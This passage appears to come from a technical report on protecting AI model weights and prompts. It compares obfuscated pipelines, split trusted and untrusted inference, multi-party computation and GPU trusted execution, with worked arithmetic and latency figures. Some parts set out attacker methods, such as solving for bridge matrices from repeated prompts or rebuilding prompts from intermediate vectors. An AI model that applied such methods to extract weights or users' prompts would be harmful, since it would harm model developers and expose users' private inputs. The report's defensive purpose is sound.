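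A thief who stole the 10 before the second change and the 0.15 after it would have a model that multiplies by 1.5 instead of 6. In a real model, the weights on either side of the boundary are matrices V and U, and the operators use a random matrix T and its inverse:

(V · T) · (T⁻¹ · U) = V · U.

To join pieces from different times, the thief needs the product of all the matrices used in between, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix. The operators delete each T after using it, so nobody should have the complete product. However, participants in a change know its matrix, so they can connect pieces from the intervals before and after it. Newcomers must therefore wait two intervals before receiving a part.

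The matrices are mostly random rotations and reflections. These change the direction of a vector but not its length, so rounding errors build up slowly.

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, make the parts harder to combine. Each layer adds its input to its output, which ties the random matrix at one end of a part to the matrix at the other end, so the thief needs every part from within the same three consecutive intervals. Without this link, the thief would only need each pair of neighbouring parts to come from similar times.

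Long and colleagues estimate the risk when the system assigns computers to parts at random. If an attacker controls a fraction f of the computers, and each of s parts runs on r of them, the chance of having held every part after m intervals is

[1 − (1 − f)^(r·m)]^s

without the random matrices. With them it is

1 − (1 − [1 − (1 − f)^(3r)]^s)^(m−2),

which is roughly m · (3·f·r)^s when that number is small.

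Suppose the attacker controls 1% of the computers, each of the model's ten parts runs on three computers, and the matrices change every 30 seconds. Without the matrices, the attacker would have a 98% chance of having held every part after 100 minutes. The matrices reduce the chance of getting a usable set to 0.0025% over a year, but if the model has five parts instead of ten, that chance is about 99%. The formula assumes that the attacker gets new random parts every interval, but Long and colleagues recommend keeping each computer on the same part, which should lower the risk considerably.

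The five custodians in the running example are fixed, so nobody can rejoin to obtain another part. The benefit for them is that all five breaches would have to overlap. If each breach lasted one day, at a random time in the same year, the chance that all five overlapped would be about three in ten billion. A patient thief could keep access to each operator while breaching the others, so the operators also need to find and end breaches quickly.

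#### Cost and resistance to repair

Long and colleagues tested the method on Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). After 10,000 changes, both models predicted text almost exactly as well as before. At the lower numerical precision normally used to run models, errors accumulated until the output became unusable, unless the operators kept a more precise copy on disk and applied the changes to that copy. At one change every 30 seconds, 10,000 changes take only about three and a half days, so a long-running service would need a longer test.

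The reported overhead is 3% in response time, 0.1% in network traffic and 10% in GPU memory. The 3% looks high, since each change took about 0.05 seconds, less than 0.2% of a 30-second interval. Either delay is small compared with the time tokens take to travel between distant operators. All the tests simulated the operators on one machine, so they did not include real network delays.

The researchers also tested whether an attacker who collected every part of the model, but at different times, could repair it. They treated each layer of the Llama model as a separate part and combined mismatched versions of the layers. The result predicted text about as badly as an untrained model. Retraining it to a fixed standard took at least 60% of the tokens needed to reach that standard from scratch.

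This test on a language model shows more protection than most of the results for image classifiers, but it falls short of the company's own goal. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) states that extracting a usable model should take more computing power than training one from scratch. The 60% may also fall with better attacks. An attacker could try to learn only the bridge matrices instead of retraining every weight. Each of these matrices has about 4 million numbers in the 1-billion-parameter model.

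Someone who saw the same text pass through a boundary at both times could calculate the bridge matrix directly. If X is the set of vectors seen at the earlier time and Y the set seen later, then Y = X · bridge, which is a system of linear equations. For the Llama model, about 2,000 sufficiently varied tokens would be enough to solve it. An attacker who was also a customer might obtain both sets of vectors by sending the same prompt twice. Long and colleagues argue that such attempts are impractical and easy to block, but an operator of a public service can't easily stop customers from repeating prompts.

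None of this protects against a coalition that holds every part. Long and colleagues assume that most participants are honest and that no attacker has enough computing power to run the whole model. Five custodians in one company, or with the same administrator, would not satisfy that assumption.

A large network also lacks the simple veto that five operators have, because no single participant can shut the model down when many strangers hold copies of every part. Long calls this the "No-Off Problem". Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method also prevents people from inspecting the complete weights for safety problems. A developer worried about dangerous uses of its model might therefore prefer a few known operators to a large anonymous pool, even though the pool would be harder to breach all at once.

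### A small trusted part and a large untrusted one

The parts don't have to be equal. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) divides a model between a small, expensive server that the developer trusts and a cheap machine that an attacker may control completely. The researchers, mostly at Microsoft, wanted to run models on customers' laptops and phones without revealing the weights.

They split selected weight matrices so that the trusted server keeps the most informative components and the untrusted machine does most of the arithmetic. In simplified form, a matrix W becomes the sum of a trusted part A and an untrusted part B. For any vector x,

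x · W = x · A + x · B,

so the two machines can calculate their terms separately and add them. The trusted server should do no more than about a tenth of the work.

If the server sent back x · A unchanged, an attacker could collect enough answers to solve for A. The server therefore adds random noise it prepared in advance, which makes its messages look like random numbers to the untrusted machine. A later step removes the effect of the noise, so the final answer matches the undivided model's.

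This masking protects the messages, but the exposed part of the model must also be nearly useless on its own. Refael and colleagues call a split safe if an attacker with the exposed part can reconstruct the model no better than someone who can only query it. They hypothesize that language models can be split this way, and support the hypothesis with experiments. Retraining the exposed part restored some of its performance, and they suggest keeping more of the model on the trusted server to limit this.

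They criticise earlier partial protections on similar grounds. One scheme hid only the final layers but reduced the model's quality and required retraining. Another chose the hidden weights automatically but gave no guarantee against an attacker who observed the model running. The same objection applies to SLIP's exposed part, since tests can show only that the attacks tried so far have failed. The results for A3C, where a tiny layer was the hardest to replace, suggest that a small hidden part can be valuable, but that finding the right part requires experiments on each model.

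An attacker who owns one of the untrusted machines needs only the trusted part to complete the model, so the trusted server is effectively a single custodian. If that server has a 5% chance of being breached, splitting the model gives no better protection than keeping all the weights there. But if the exposed part is worthless on its own, the developer can add more untrusted machines without increasing that risk, much as it can with encrypted copies.

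Each split layer also needs an exchange between the two machines. Refael and colleagues describe the effect on response times as minimal, but it depends on how far apart the machines are. If ten layers need the trusted server and each message takes 20 ms each way, the exchanges add 400 ms to every token.

### What operators can learn about prompts

Each operator in a pipeline sees a vector for every token of every request. The first operator normally also receives the prompt, and the last generates the answer's tokens. The operators in between see only vectors, but these contain information about the text.

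*Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) considers a participant that does its work correctly but records the vectors and later tries to rebuild the prompt from them. A simple approach is to feed a vector into the model's output layer, which normally turns vectors into words. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) found that this recovers the current word poorly because that layer predicts the next word. Most operators also wouldn't have the output layer.

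An operator that also has the earlier layers, because the model is public or because it colludes with its neighbours, can use a much stronger method. In most language models, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the operator can try every possible first token, keep the one that produces the vector it saw, and repeat this for each later token.

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 1,000-token prompt takes at most 128 million trials. If each trial runs only the first 16 of 80 layers, the total cost is about $130 at RAND's estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens. Small rounding differences between machines could complicate the comparison, but they probably wouldn't prevent it.

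Images are exposed too. *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks* (2026) describes attacks by an operator who can't inspect the rest of the model and never interferes with it. The operator learns from other images how visual patterns appear in the vectors, then uses this to reconstruct a customer's image. The layers mix information from the image and the text, but *Inverting the Hidden* (2026) found that the vectors for each remain distinguishable.

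Encrypting the links hides the vectors from eavesdroppers but not from the operators, who need to calculate with them. SLIP doesn't hide prompts from the untrusted machine either, since its protocol gives the input to both sides. Dividing a model can therefore make its weights safer but its users' prompts less safe. A thief has a 5% chance of breaching a single host and reading the prompts, but a 22.6% chance of breaching at least one of five operators and seeing either the prompts or vectors that might reveal them.

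## Computing on secret-shared weights

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) lets the custodians run the model on secret shares of the weights instead of readable parts. Each custodian sees only numbers that look random. As with a model divided among operators, there is no receiving host to breach.

Computing on secret-shared weights adds a large delay to every token. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems that run language models and similar networks under cryptographic protection. They estimate that a 70-billion-parameter model would take 1,000 to 100,000 times as long per token as it does without protection.

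### Adding and multiplying shares

In additive sharing, the simplest kind, the shares add up to the secret. Suppose two custodians share the weight 7, with all arithmetic modulo 100. Custodian 1 holds 31 and custodian 2 holds 76, which add up to 107, or 7 modulo 100. A user splits the input 5 the same way, into 62 and 43.

To add the weight and the input, each custodian adds its share of the weight to its share of the input. Custodian 1 gets 93 and custodian 2 gets 19, which add up to 12 modulo 100. They don't need to exchange any messages.

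Multiplication is harder because the product of 31 + 76 and 62 + 43 includes 31 · 43, and neither custodian knows both numbers. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver: two random numbers a and b and their product c. Someone prepares the triple and secret-shares it between the custodians in advance. In this example, the triple is (2, 3, 6).

| | Actual value | Custodian 1 | Custodian 2 |
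|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 7 | 31 | 76 |
| Input | 5 | 62 | 43 |
| a | 2 | 90 | 12 |
| b | 3 | 45 | 58 |
| c = a · b | 6 | 27 | 79 |

Each custodian subtracts its share of a from its share of the weight, which gives 41 and 64. They send each other these results and add them, so both learn that the weight minus a is 5. They do the same for the input and learn that the input minus b is 2. The product then follows from a formula that Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *FESC*, also use:

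weight · input = c + 5·b + 2·a + 5·2 = 6 + 15 + 4 + 10 = 35.

Neither custodian knows a, b or c, but each can apply the formula to its shares. Custodian 1 calculates 27 + 5·45 + 2·90 + 10 = 442, which is 42 modulo 100. Custodian 2 omits the final 10 and calculates 79 + 5·58 + 2·12 = 393, which is 93 modulo 100. The results add up to 135, or 35 modulo 100.

Both custodians saw the 5, but they learn nothing about the weight from it, because a could have been any number. They would learn something if the same a hid two different weights. If the second weight were 9, they would see 7 and know that the second weight was 2 larger than the first.

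The same method multiplies whole matrices, and each multiplication takes one exchange of messages, however large the matrices are. Because the weights don't change between requests, the custodians can exchange the masked weights once and keep them. Each request then needs a new b and c but can reuse a.

Real systems often use 64-bit numbers instead of a modulus of 100. A weight that occupied 1 byte then takes 8 bytes in each share, so each custodian in the running example must store 3.2 TB. Reading that at 5 GB/s takes 640 seconds, compared with 80 for the original model, so MPC lengthens the cold start as well. The calculations are also poorly suited to accelerators. According to *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026), GPUs have no fast way to multiply matrices of 64-bit integers, and approximate arithmetic can't be used because a single rounding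 error in a share changes the secret.

### Why softmax is slow

Besides multiplying and adding, a language model has to perform non-linear steps, many of which depend on comparing numbers. Suppose that, modulo 100, the values from 50 to 99 stand for negative numbers. To find out whether the weight is negative, the custodians need to know whether their shares, 31 and 76, add up to more than 100, and neither can tell from its own share. They have to work through the digits together, and each step depends on the one before.

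Softmax combines several such operations. It turns a list of scores into positive fractions that add up to 1, and the attention step uses these fractions to set how much each earlier token counts. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, it gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A computer normally finds the largest score, subtracts it from all of them, takes the exponential of each result, and divides each exponential by their total. When the scores are secret-shared, the custodians find the largest one through rounds of pairwise comparisons, and approximate the exponentials and the division with many multiplications.

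Even ordinary multiplication needs a non-linear step. If the custodians store numbers in hundredths, 1.5 times 2 becomes 150 · 200 = 30,000, which they must divide by 100 to return to hundredths. Dividing each share separately can give the wrong answer when the shares add up to more than the modulus.

Non-linear steps can take many more rounds than matrix multiplication. A round is an exchange of messages that the custodians must finish before they can continue. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes protocols for image classifiers in which multiplying two matrices takes one round, while replacing negative numbers with zero, a common non-linear step, takes 12. Finding the largest of 128 scores by the same method would take 84 rounds, not counting any exponentials or division.

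### Sharing a function instead of a number

Function secret sharing reduces rounds of communication by preparing the answers in advance. Suppose two servers hold shares of a secret number from 0 to 9 and must compute whether it is at least 5. A dealer chooses a random mask, say 6, and gives each server a share of it. If the secret number is 7, the servers add their shares of the mask to their shares of the number and reveal the sum modulo 10, which is 3.

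The dealer has also prepared a table with the answer for each of the ten possible masked values. The entry for 3 is "yes", because subtracting the mask gives 7. The dealer splits this table into two tables of random-looking bits and gives one to each server. The bits in the two tables differ where the answer is yes and match where it is no. Each server looks up entry 3 in its own table and now holds a share of the answer. Neither server learns the answer, and they exchanged only the masked number.

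A table for 64-bit numbers would have about 18 billion billion entries. Function secret sharing compresses each server's table into a short key from which the server can calculate any entry. The drug-prediction system makes 12,624 comparisons per input, and the keys for them take up more than 10 MB per server, or about 800 bytes per comparison. The servers can use each key only once, for the same reason they can't reuse a mask.

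*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) applies this idea to most of the non-linear steps in a language model. It divides each function's possible inputs into intervals and approximates the function by a simple polynomial on each interval. The servers use one key to make all the necessary comparisons and a second to get shares of the right polynomial's coefficients. They then evaluate the polynomial with Beaver triples.

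### Distance between the custodians

The delay for one pass through the model is roughly

local computation + rounds × round-trip time + bytes sent / bandwidth.

A thousand rounds take 0.2 seconds if a message and its reply take 0.2 ms, as within a data centre, and 40 seconds if they take 40 ms, as between distant sites. Faster processors and more bandwidth don't reduce this part of the delay.

In *Federated Inference*, Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with three custodians on small cloud servers. They ran two image classifiers, LeNet and the larger ResNet-18, on one image at a time.

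| Location of the custodians | Round trip | LeNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data-centre zone in Stockholm | 0.2 ms | 0.3 s | 6.2 s |
| Different zones in Stockholm | 1.2 ms | 0.6 s | 7.1 s |
| London, Paris and Stockholm | 6–32 ms | 9.1 s | 44 s |
| Seoul and Stockholm | about 250 ms | 73 s | 310 s |
| South Africa, Sweden and South Korea | 170–295 ms | 84 s | 366 s |

Bandwidth also fell with distance, from 4.9 gigabits per second in Stockholm to about 0.1 on the longest routes, so round trips don't account for the whole increase. However, bandwidth between the Stockholm zones was almost the same as within a single zone, and LeNet still took nearly twice as long across zones.

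Language models need more rounds. Ma and colleagues used a version of the delay formula to project how long FuseFSS would take to run BERT-large, an older language model with 24 layers. They got 8.5 seconds on a network with a 0.5 ms round trip and 23.4 seconds on one with a 4 ms round trip and less bandwidth. Both figures imply about 2,230 rounds, or 93 per layer.

If each of the running example's 80 layers needed as many rounds, every token would take about 7,400 rounds. The rounds alone would add 1.5 seconds per token within a data centre and five minutes per token between sites with a 40 ms round trip. Splitting the readable model into a pipeline across five operators at the same distance would add only 0.1 seconds. Placing custodians far enough apart that no single burglar or court can reach them all therefore slows every response.

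### How fast current systems are

Ma and colleagues compared FuseFSS with SIGMA, a leading system from 2024 that also uses function secret sharing. Each of the two servers had one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU. The times below are for one pass through the model, which produces at most one new token, and exclude the time needed to prepare and deliver the keys.

| Model | Tokens processed | SIGMA | FuseFSS | SIGMA's keys | FuseFSS's keys |
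|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 128 | 4.0 s | 3.0 s | 49 GB | 37 GB |
| GPT-Neo | 128 | 6.3 s | 5.1 s | 82 GB | 66 GB |
| LLaMA-7B | 64 | 10.9 s | 8.9 s | 146 GB | 134 GB |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 64 | 12.5 s | 10.6 s | 175 GB | 160 GB |

These measurements include little network delay. For BERT-large, FuseFSS spent 2.6 of its 3.0 seconds computing. Non-linear steps and rescaling took 55% of SIGMA's time on that model and 41% of FuseFSS's. On the projected network with a 4 ms round trip, FuseFSS's advantage over SIGMA shrinks from 26% to 12%, because the two systems need almost the same number of communication rounds.

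The results for LLaMA are probably the best recent figures for models with 7 billion parameters or more, but inference is still far too slow for conversation. A pass over only 16 tokens took LLaMA-7B 5.6 seconds and used 69 GB of keys. If each new token needed as much time and key data, a 500-token answer would take 46 minutes and use 34 TB of keys. Saving the results for earlier tokens might reduce both, but Ma and colleagues did not time the generation of a longer answer.

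Delivering the keys would often take longer than using them. Sending 134 GB at the running example's 5 GB/s takes 27 seconds, three times as long as the pass. A dealer can send keys ahead of time, but a burst of requests could use up the supply.

FuseFSS also assumes by default that the weights are public and only the prompts are secret. Each server can then multiply its share of the prompt by the weights without sending any messages. Ma and colleagues say their method also works with secret-shared weights, but every multiplication by a weight matrix would then need a triple and an exchange of messages. The times in the table are therefore lower bounds for a developer who wants to hide the weights.

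Such systems have improved since the first ones, but it is hard to measure by how much. In 2023, PUMA, a system for three servers, took about five minutes to produce a token with LLaMA-7B. That time covers the whole process, not just the part after the keys have arrived. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs of systems in their review and found only one with directly comparable published results. Every reported speedup came with another change, such as a simpler model or different hardware.

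By the review's count, the record for a conventional model under full cryptographic protection has stood at 13 billion parameters since SIGMA set it in 2024. A later system ran a 16.4-billion-parameter model that uses only about 2.8 billion parameters for each token. Another reached 70 billion by encrypting only part of the calculation. Shortcuts like this can be dangerous, and the review mentions an attack that recovered weights from systems that only shuffled them.

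Das and colleagues also projected the time and data needed to run a 405-billion-parameter model, almost the size of the running example. A system like SIGMA would need 384 seconds, 188 GB of messages and 4.9 TB of keys for each token. A 500-token answer would take more than two days, and delivering the keys for just one token at 5 GB/s would take 16 minutes. A system like PUMA would take 2.6 hours per token.

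The estimate of 384 seconds per token may be too low. It is only ten times SIGMA's measured time for a model about a thirtieth of the size. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, each token would take 20 minutes.

#### Whom the weights are hidden from

Das and colleagues count 49 of the 62 systems as protecting both prompts and weights, but this usually means hiding the weights from the customer. In FESC, for example, the server that runs the model has all the weights in readable form. That server belongs in the access structure as a group of one, as it would without cryptography.

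FESC also shows how slow long prompts can be. It combines MPC with homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate directly on encrypted data, and it replaces the attention step with one whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. It still took 77.3 minutes to process 2,048 tokens with a 12-layer model on one NVIDIA A100 GPU.

To hide the weights from every server, a developer has to split them into secret shares before they leave its site, and all the servers have to follow the protocol. Zhou and colleagues found that customers can't adopt any of the cryptographic protections against a provider without its cooperation. This is less of an obstacle here, because the developer wants the protection and chooses the custodians.

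### More than two custodians

Additive sharing works with any number of custodians. Seo and colleagues used it to share the weights themselves, so that all the custodians would have to collude to rebuild them. They ran a small image classifier with about a million parameters on a laptop, with no network between the custodians. The classifier took half a millisecond without protection, 0.47 seconds with two custodians, 1.2 seconds with three, 1.8 with four and 3.3 with five.

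They attribute the sevenfold increase to the protocol and say that the laptop had enough capacity to run the custodians in parallel. But the laptop had only eight processor cores, so competition for them may explain part of the increase. Separate machines would avoid that competition but add network delays.

Custodians can also calculate with Shamir shares. In the earlier example, five custodians hold the shares 2, 1, 4, 11 and 9 of the weight 7, modulo 13. Suppose a user shares the input 5 with the polynomial 5 + x + 3x², which gives the shares 9, 6, 9, 5 and 7. Each custodian multiplies its two shares, and the products are 5, 6, 10, 3 and 11. These lie on the product of the two quadratics, which is a polynomial of degree four. Its value at zero is

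5·5 − 10·6 + 10·10 − 5·3 + 11 = 61,

which leaves 9, the same remainder as 35.

Rebuilding a polynomial of degree four takes five custodians instead of three, so the custodians have to reduce the degree before the next multiplication. In the method that Zhang and colleagues build on, each custodian adds its share of a random mask to its product and sends the result to one custodian. That custodian rebuilds the masked product and shares it again with a new quadratic, and then each custodian subtracts its share of the mask. The custodians prepare the masks together, so they don't need a dealer.

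With this method, a thief must compromise three of the five custodians to obtain the weights, but the model can run only while all five are available. In the running example, the risk of compromise is 0.12%, the same as with a 3-of-5 threshold, and downtime is 4.9%, the same as with a 5-of-5 rule.

#### Packing several values together

Zhang and colleagues reduce the traffic by packing several values into each polynomial. This is the ramp scheme described earlier, in which each polynomial holds k − z values, so for a given k, packing in more values lowers z.

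Tests of the method used 11 to 63 custodians and VGG16, a classifier for small images. They ran on a fast network with a 0.2 ms round trip and a speed of 10 gigabits per second, and on a slow one with 40 ms and 100 megabits per second. The measured times exclude preparation.

| Custodians | Needed to rebuild the weights (k) | Can pool shares and learn nothing (z) | Fast network | Slow network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
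| 11 | 6 | 4 | 13 s | 336 s |
| 11 | 6 | 3 | 8 s | 262 s |
| 63 | 32 | 20 | 57 s | 477 s |
| 63 | 32 | 3 | 33 s | 344 s |

If z stays at 3, going from 11 custodians to 63 cuts the data each one sends, including during preparation, by about two thirds, but the calculation gets slower on both networks. The researchers had only 11 servers, so custodians in the larger groups had to share machines, and separate servers might have been faster. Even so, these results give no evidence that adding custodians makes a response faster.

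Packing mainly reduces the slowdown that comes with a large group of custodians. With 63 custodians and a smaller classifier, it made the calculation on the slow network 2.4 to 2.6 times faster than an earlier method without packing. With 11 custodians, it was slower than the earlier method because the extra computation took more time than the reduced traffic saved.

These times exclude preparation, which with 11 custodians and z = 3 took another 29 seconds on the fast network and 397 on the slow one. The custodians can prepare before a request arrives, but they have to repeat the work for each one.

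### Who has to collude

Systems for two servers usually assume that the servers don't collude. Systems based on Shamir shares assume an honest majority, meaning that fewer than half of the custodians collude. Systems with a dealer also assume that the dealer keeps its random numbers secret.

In the multiplication example, both custodians saw that the weight minus a was 5. The dealer knows that a is 2, so the dealer and either custodian can together work out that the weight is 7. A setup with two servers and a dealer therefore has a 2-of-3 threshold, even though it is usually described as having only two servers.

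With the running example's 5% chance of a breach for each party, the chances of compromise are as follows.

| Arrangement | Smallest groups that can obtain the weights | Chance of compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers, no dealer | Both servers | 0.25% |
| Two servers and a dealer | Any two of the three | 0.73% |
| Three servers, honest majority | Any two | 0.73% |
| Five servers, honest majority | Any three | 0.12% |
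| Five servers, additive sharing, no dealer | All five | 0.00003% |
| Five servers, additive sharing and a dealer | The dealer and any server, or all five servers | 1.1% |

In a system with a dealer, going from two servers to five makes a compromise more likely, because a thief who has breached the dealer needs only one server and has five to try instead of two. Each extra server also slows every response and is another party the dealer could collude with.

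The dealer could erase most of its random numbers once it has distributed them. But if the custodians keep the masked weights to save traffic, the dealer needs the same a for every request and has to store it. The stored values of a are almost as sensitive as the weights, because any custodian that obtained them could unmask the whole model.

The developer could act as the dealer. Because it already has the weights, it would learn nothing new by colluding with a custodian. But a dealer has to supply new keys for as long as the model runs, so the developer would have to keep a machine online, even if it stored its original copy of the weights offline. A thief who breached that machine and one custodian's server could obtain the weights without touching the original copy.

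Without a dealer, the effect of adding a custodian depends on the threshold. Under additive sharing, each new custodian is another that a thief must breach, but it must also be available for every computation and it slows the computation down. In protocols that assume an honest majority, going from three custodians to five raises the number a thief must breach from two to three.

Adding a sixth custodian leaves the threshold at three, because multiplying shares with a threshold of four takes seven custodians. More groups of three can then reconstruct the weights, as with stored shares. But the model can keep running while one custodian is down, which cuts downtime from 4.9% to 0.15%.

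Even custodians who don't collude can usually see the model's architecture, the sizes of its matrices and the length of each prompt. The prompts themselves stay hidden, which protects users but also prevents the developer from checking them for misuse. Ma and colleagues suggest limiting who can use the model and how often, and checking its outputs.

### Custodians who break the rules

Most of these guarantees also assume that every custodian is semi-honest, meaning that it follows the protocol but may study everything it receives. Das and colleagues found that 55 of the 62 systems make this assumption, and only 4 protect against malicious custodians, which may send anything. The assumption is unreliable for guarding weights, because a thief who breaches a custodian can probably change its software as well as read its memory.

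In the multiplication example, suppose custodian 2 sends 65 instead of 64. Both custodians then calculate the weight minus a as 6, and the formula gives 6 + 18 + 4 + 12 = 40, which is 8 times 5. Custodian 2 has raised the weight by 1 without knowing the weight's value, as it could also do by altering a stored share. A thief who could introduce such errors while the model is running, and also see the answers, might learn about the weights by choosing errors and observing their effects.

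One defence is to give every value a secret tag. Suppose the custodians hold shares of a secret key, 4, that none of them knows. The tag for the weight 7 is 4 · 7 = 28, and they hold shares of the tag as well as of the weight. A custodian that changes the 7 to an 8 would have to raise the tag by 4, but it doesn't know the key and would have to guess, which would almost never succeed with 64-bit numbers. The custodians check the tags before they release an answer and stop if one is wrong.

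The tags require more storage and more calculation for every multiplication. They also let any custodian halt the model by sending a false value, although with additive sharing a custodian could already halt it by going offline. The measured times for FuseFSS, the packed method and the experiments by Seo and colleagues all come from semi-honest protocols, so protection against malicious custodians would add to already long delays.

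## Running the model in trusted execution environments

MPC is slow because the custodians calculate with numbers that none of them can read. A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets the chips do ordinary arithmetic on the readable weights and relies on hardware to block outside access, including by the machine's owner. The machine is still a reconstruction point, but if the hardware works as intended, an administrator who controls all the machine's other software can't read the weights.

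A TEE for a large model has to cover both the CPU and the GPUs. On the CPU, the serving software runs in a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and a program called the hypervisor lets several of them share one server. Normally the hypervisor can read everything in a virtual machine's memory. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are designed to prevent this.

### From the encrypted file to the GPU

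*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how the CPU side works. A small security processor on the CPU chip creates a separate key for each virtual machine. The chip uses that key to encrypt data before writing it to main memory and to decrypt it when reading it back. The hypervisor can read only the encrypted data, and the hardware detects any attempt to alter it or swap in an older version.

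The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so it needs a separate mechanism. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces the communication between a confidential virtual machine and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Combining its findings with the key release described earlier gives the following path for the weights.

1. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive session keys from it.
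2. The key holders check the evidence from both chips and release the data key.
3. The virtual machine downloads the encrypted weights and decrypts them in its private memory.
4. It encrypts them again with a session key and puts them in a staging buffer, an area of memory that the host can also read.
5. The GPU copies them from the buffer over the PCIe link, checks that nobody has altered them, and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory.

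How the weights are protected therefore depends on where they are. In the table, Hopper is the generation of NVIDIA GPUs that includes the H100 and H200, and Blackwell is the newer generation that includes the B200 and B300.

| Location of the weights | Protection |
|---|---|
| Storage servers and network | Encrypted with the data key |
| Main memory | Encrypted with the virtual machine's own key |
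| Staging buffer and PCIe link | Encrypted with a session key |
| GPU memory | Readable, but behind a firewall |

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes GPU memory as encrypted too. Both Gu and colleagues and Yin and Wang say instead that the data in it are unencrypted and that a firewall blocks access to them. The difference would matter if someone could tap the memory chips directly, but these sit inside the GPU's package, and trying to reach them would probably destroy it.

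Gu and colleagues tested part of the firewall by reading all 16 MB of the H100's control registers from the host. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, and NVIDIA has not published what all these registers do. They also found that the host could see the headers of some commands and estimate the size of some transfers from their timing. None of these leaks directly exposed the weights, but an attacker might be able to repeat or drop commands.

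They could not inspect the path that carries the weights themselves, because it runs through closed-source parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs. They inferred that CUDA encrypts the weights because it requests the session keys needed to do so. Asad and Grunseid provide some further evidence. When they copied 8.25 GiB from a B200 back to the CPU, the encryption library decrypted 8.44 GiB, so practically all the traffic in that direction was encrypted.

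### What attestation proves

The key holders decide whether to release the data key on the basis of attestation reports. To produce its report, an AMD chip measures the virtual machine's initial memory one page at a time:

new digest = hash(previous digest, page contents, address, page type, permissions).

Changing a single byte, or loading the same pages in a different order, changes the final digest. The chip signs the report with a key derived from its firmware version and from secrets that AMD fused into the chip. The report also has a 64-byte field that the virtual machine can fill. The software can put a hash of the key holders' challenge and its own transport key there, which ties the report to that request.

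The GPU has its own identity key, fused into the chip. Its report contains up to 64 measurements of firmware and settings, which the checking software compares with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. NVIDIA also runs the service used to check whether it has revoked a certificate. The checks therefore show that the GPU matches NVIDIA's description of a sound one, but they do not independently assess its security.

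According to Asad and colleagues, a valid report from an AMD chip proves that the chip is genuine, that it runs a particular firmware version, and that the virtual machine started with particular contents. It doesn't prove that the software is free of flaws or that nobody has broken into it since.

The initial measurement also omits everything the machine loads later, such as programs on an attached disk. The developer can cover these by including a hash of the disk in the measured software, which then rejects any disk block that doesn't match. The weights are too large to include in the initial measurement, but the tags on each encrypted block reveal any changes to them.

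Key holders who want to check the software themselves need to be able to rebuild it exactly, because even a different timestamp in one file would change the digest.

NVIDIA says that attestation is usually a one-time step at start-up and adds no delay to later requests. Its effect on cold starts is less clear. Asad and Grunseid did not time attestation or the start of the confidential virtual machine, so the loading times below don't include either.

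### Why loading slows down

Confidential mode barely affects calculations inside the GPU, but it greatly slows copying data from the CPU to the GPU. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication at 0.998 times its normal speed, while copying fell from 55.5 GB/s to 11.3 GB/s. An H200, from the previous generation, showed a similar drop, from 55.3 GB/s to 10.0 GB/s, which suggests that the encrypted copying path limits the transfer rate, rather than the speed of the GPU.

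A program uses a GPU through a CUDA context, which holds its memory and other resources. It normally divides its work into several streams so that copies and calculations can overlap. In confidential mode, all the streams in one context share a small set of secure copying channels, and Yin and Wang found that copies from different streams effectively ran one at a time. Adding contexts increases the copying speed, and the B300 reached 34.2 GB/s with several processes, each with its own context.

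Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted copying at about 10 GB/s on a B200 and found that adding CPU threads didn't help. With 16 threads, the speed fell to 5.4 GB/s. They concluded that encrypted copying can scale only across GPUs. However, they tested threads within a single context, so their result is compatible with Yin and Wang's gain from multiple contexts. Elsewhere they report 3.5 GB/s for copies into the GPU and don't explain the difference.

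#### From 287 seconds to 8.4

The loading software can matter much more than the link. Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, whose files take up about 63 GB, into a B300 in confidential mode.

| Loading method | Time |
|---|---|
| vLLM's default | 287 s |
| Default with eight threads | 57 s |
| fastsafetensors, an existing faster loader | 36 s |
| Eight persistent contexts | 20 s |
| Eight contexts prepared in advance | 8.4 s |

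The default loader averaged 0.22 GB/s, about 2% of what a single secure context could transfer. It took the same 287 seconds on another Blackwell GPU, the RTX Pro 6000, so most of the delay came from how the software prepared and copied the files.

Creating eight secure contexts took 5.2 seconds and closing them took 3.9. A version that created a new context for each of the model's 15 files still took 254 seconds. The fastest version created the contexts before loading began and closed them in the background afterwards, so its 8.4 seconds exclude most of that work. In a real cold start, the machine could create the contexts while it waits for the key.

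The times of 287 and 8.4 seconds both come from confidential mode, so the 34-fold difference between them measures the speedup from better software. Yin and Wang's summary instead describes it as a slowdown from confidential computing. They did not publish a matching time for ordinary mode.

### Loading the 400 GB model

At the speeds measured on the B300, copying the running example's 400 GB over one CPU-to-GPU path would take at best about 7 seconds in ordinary mode, 36 seconds with one secure context and 12 seconds with several processes. The copy would take 53 seconds at the average speed of the fastest GPT-OSS loader and half an hour at the default loader's speed.

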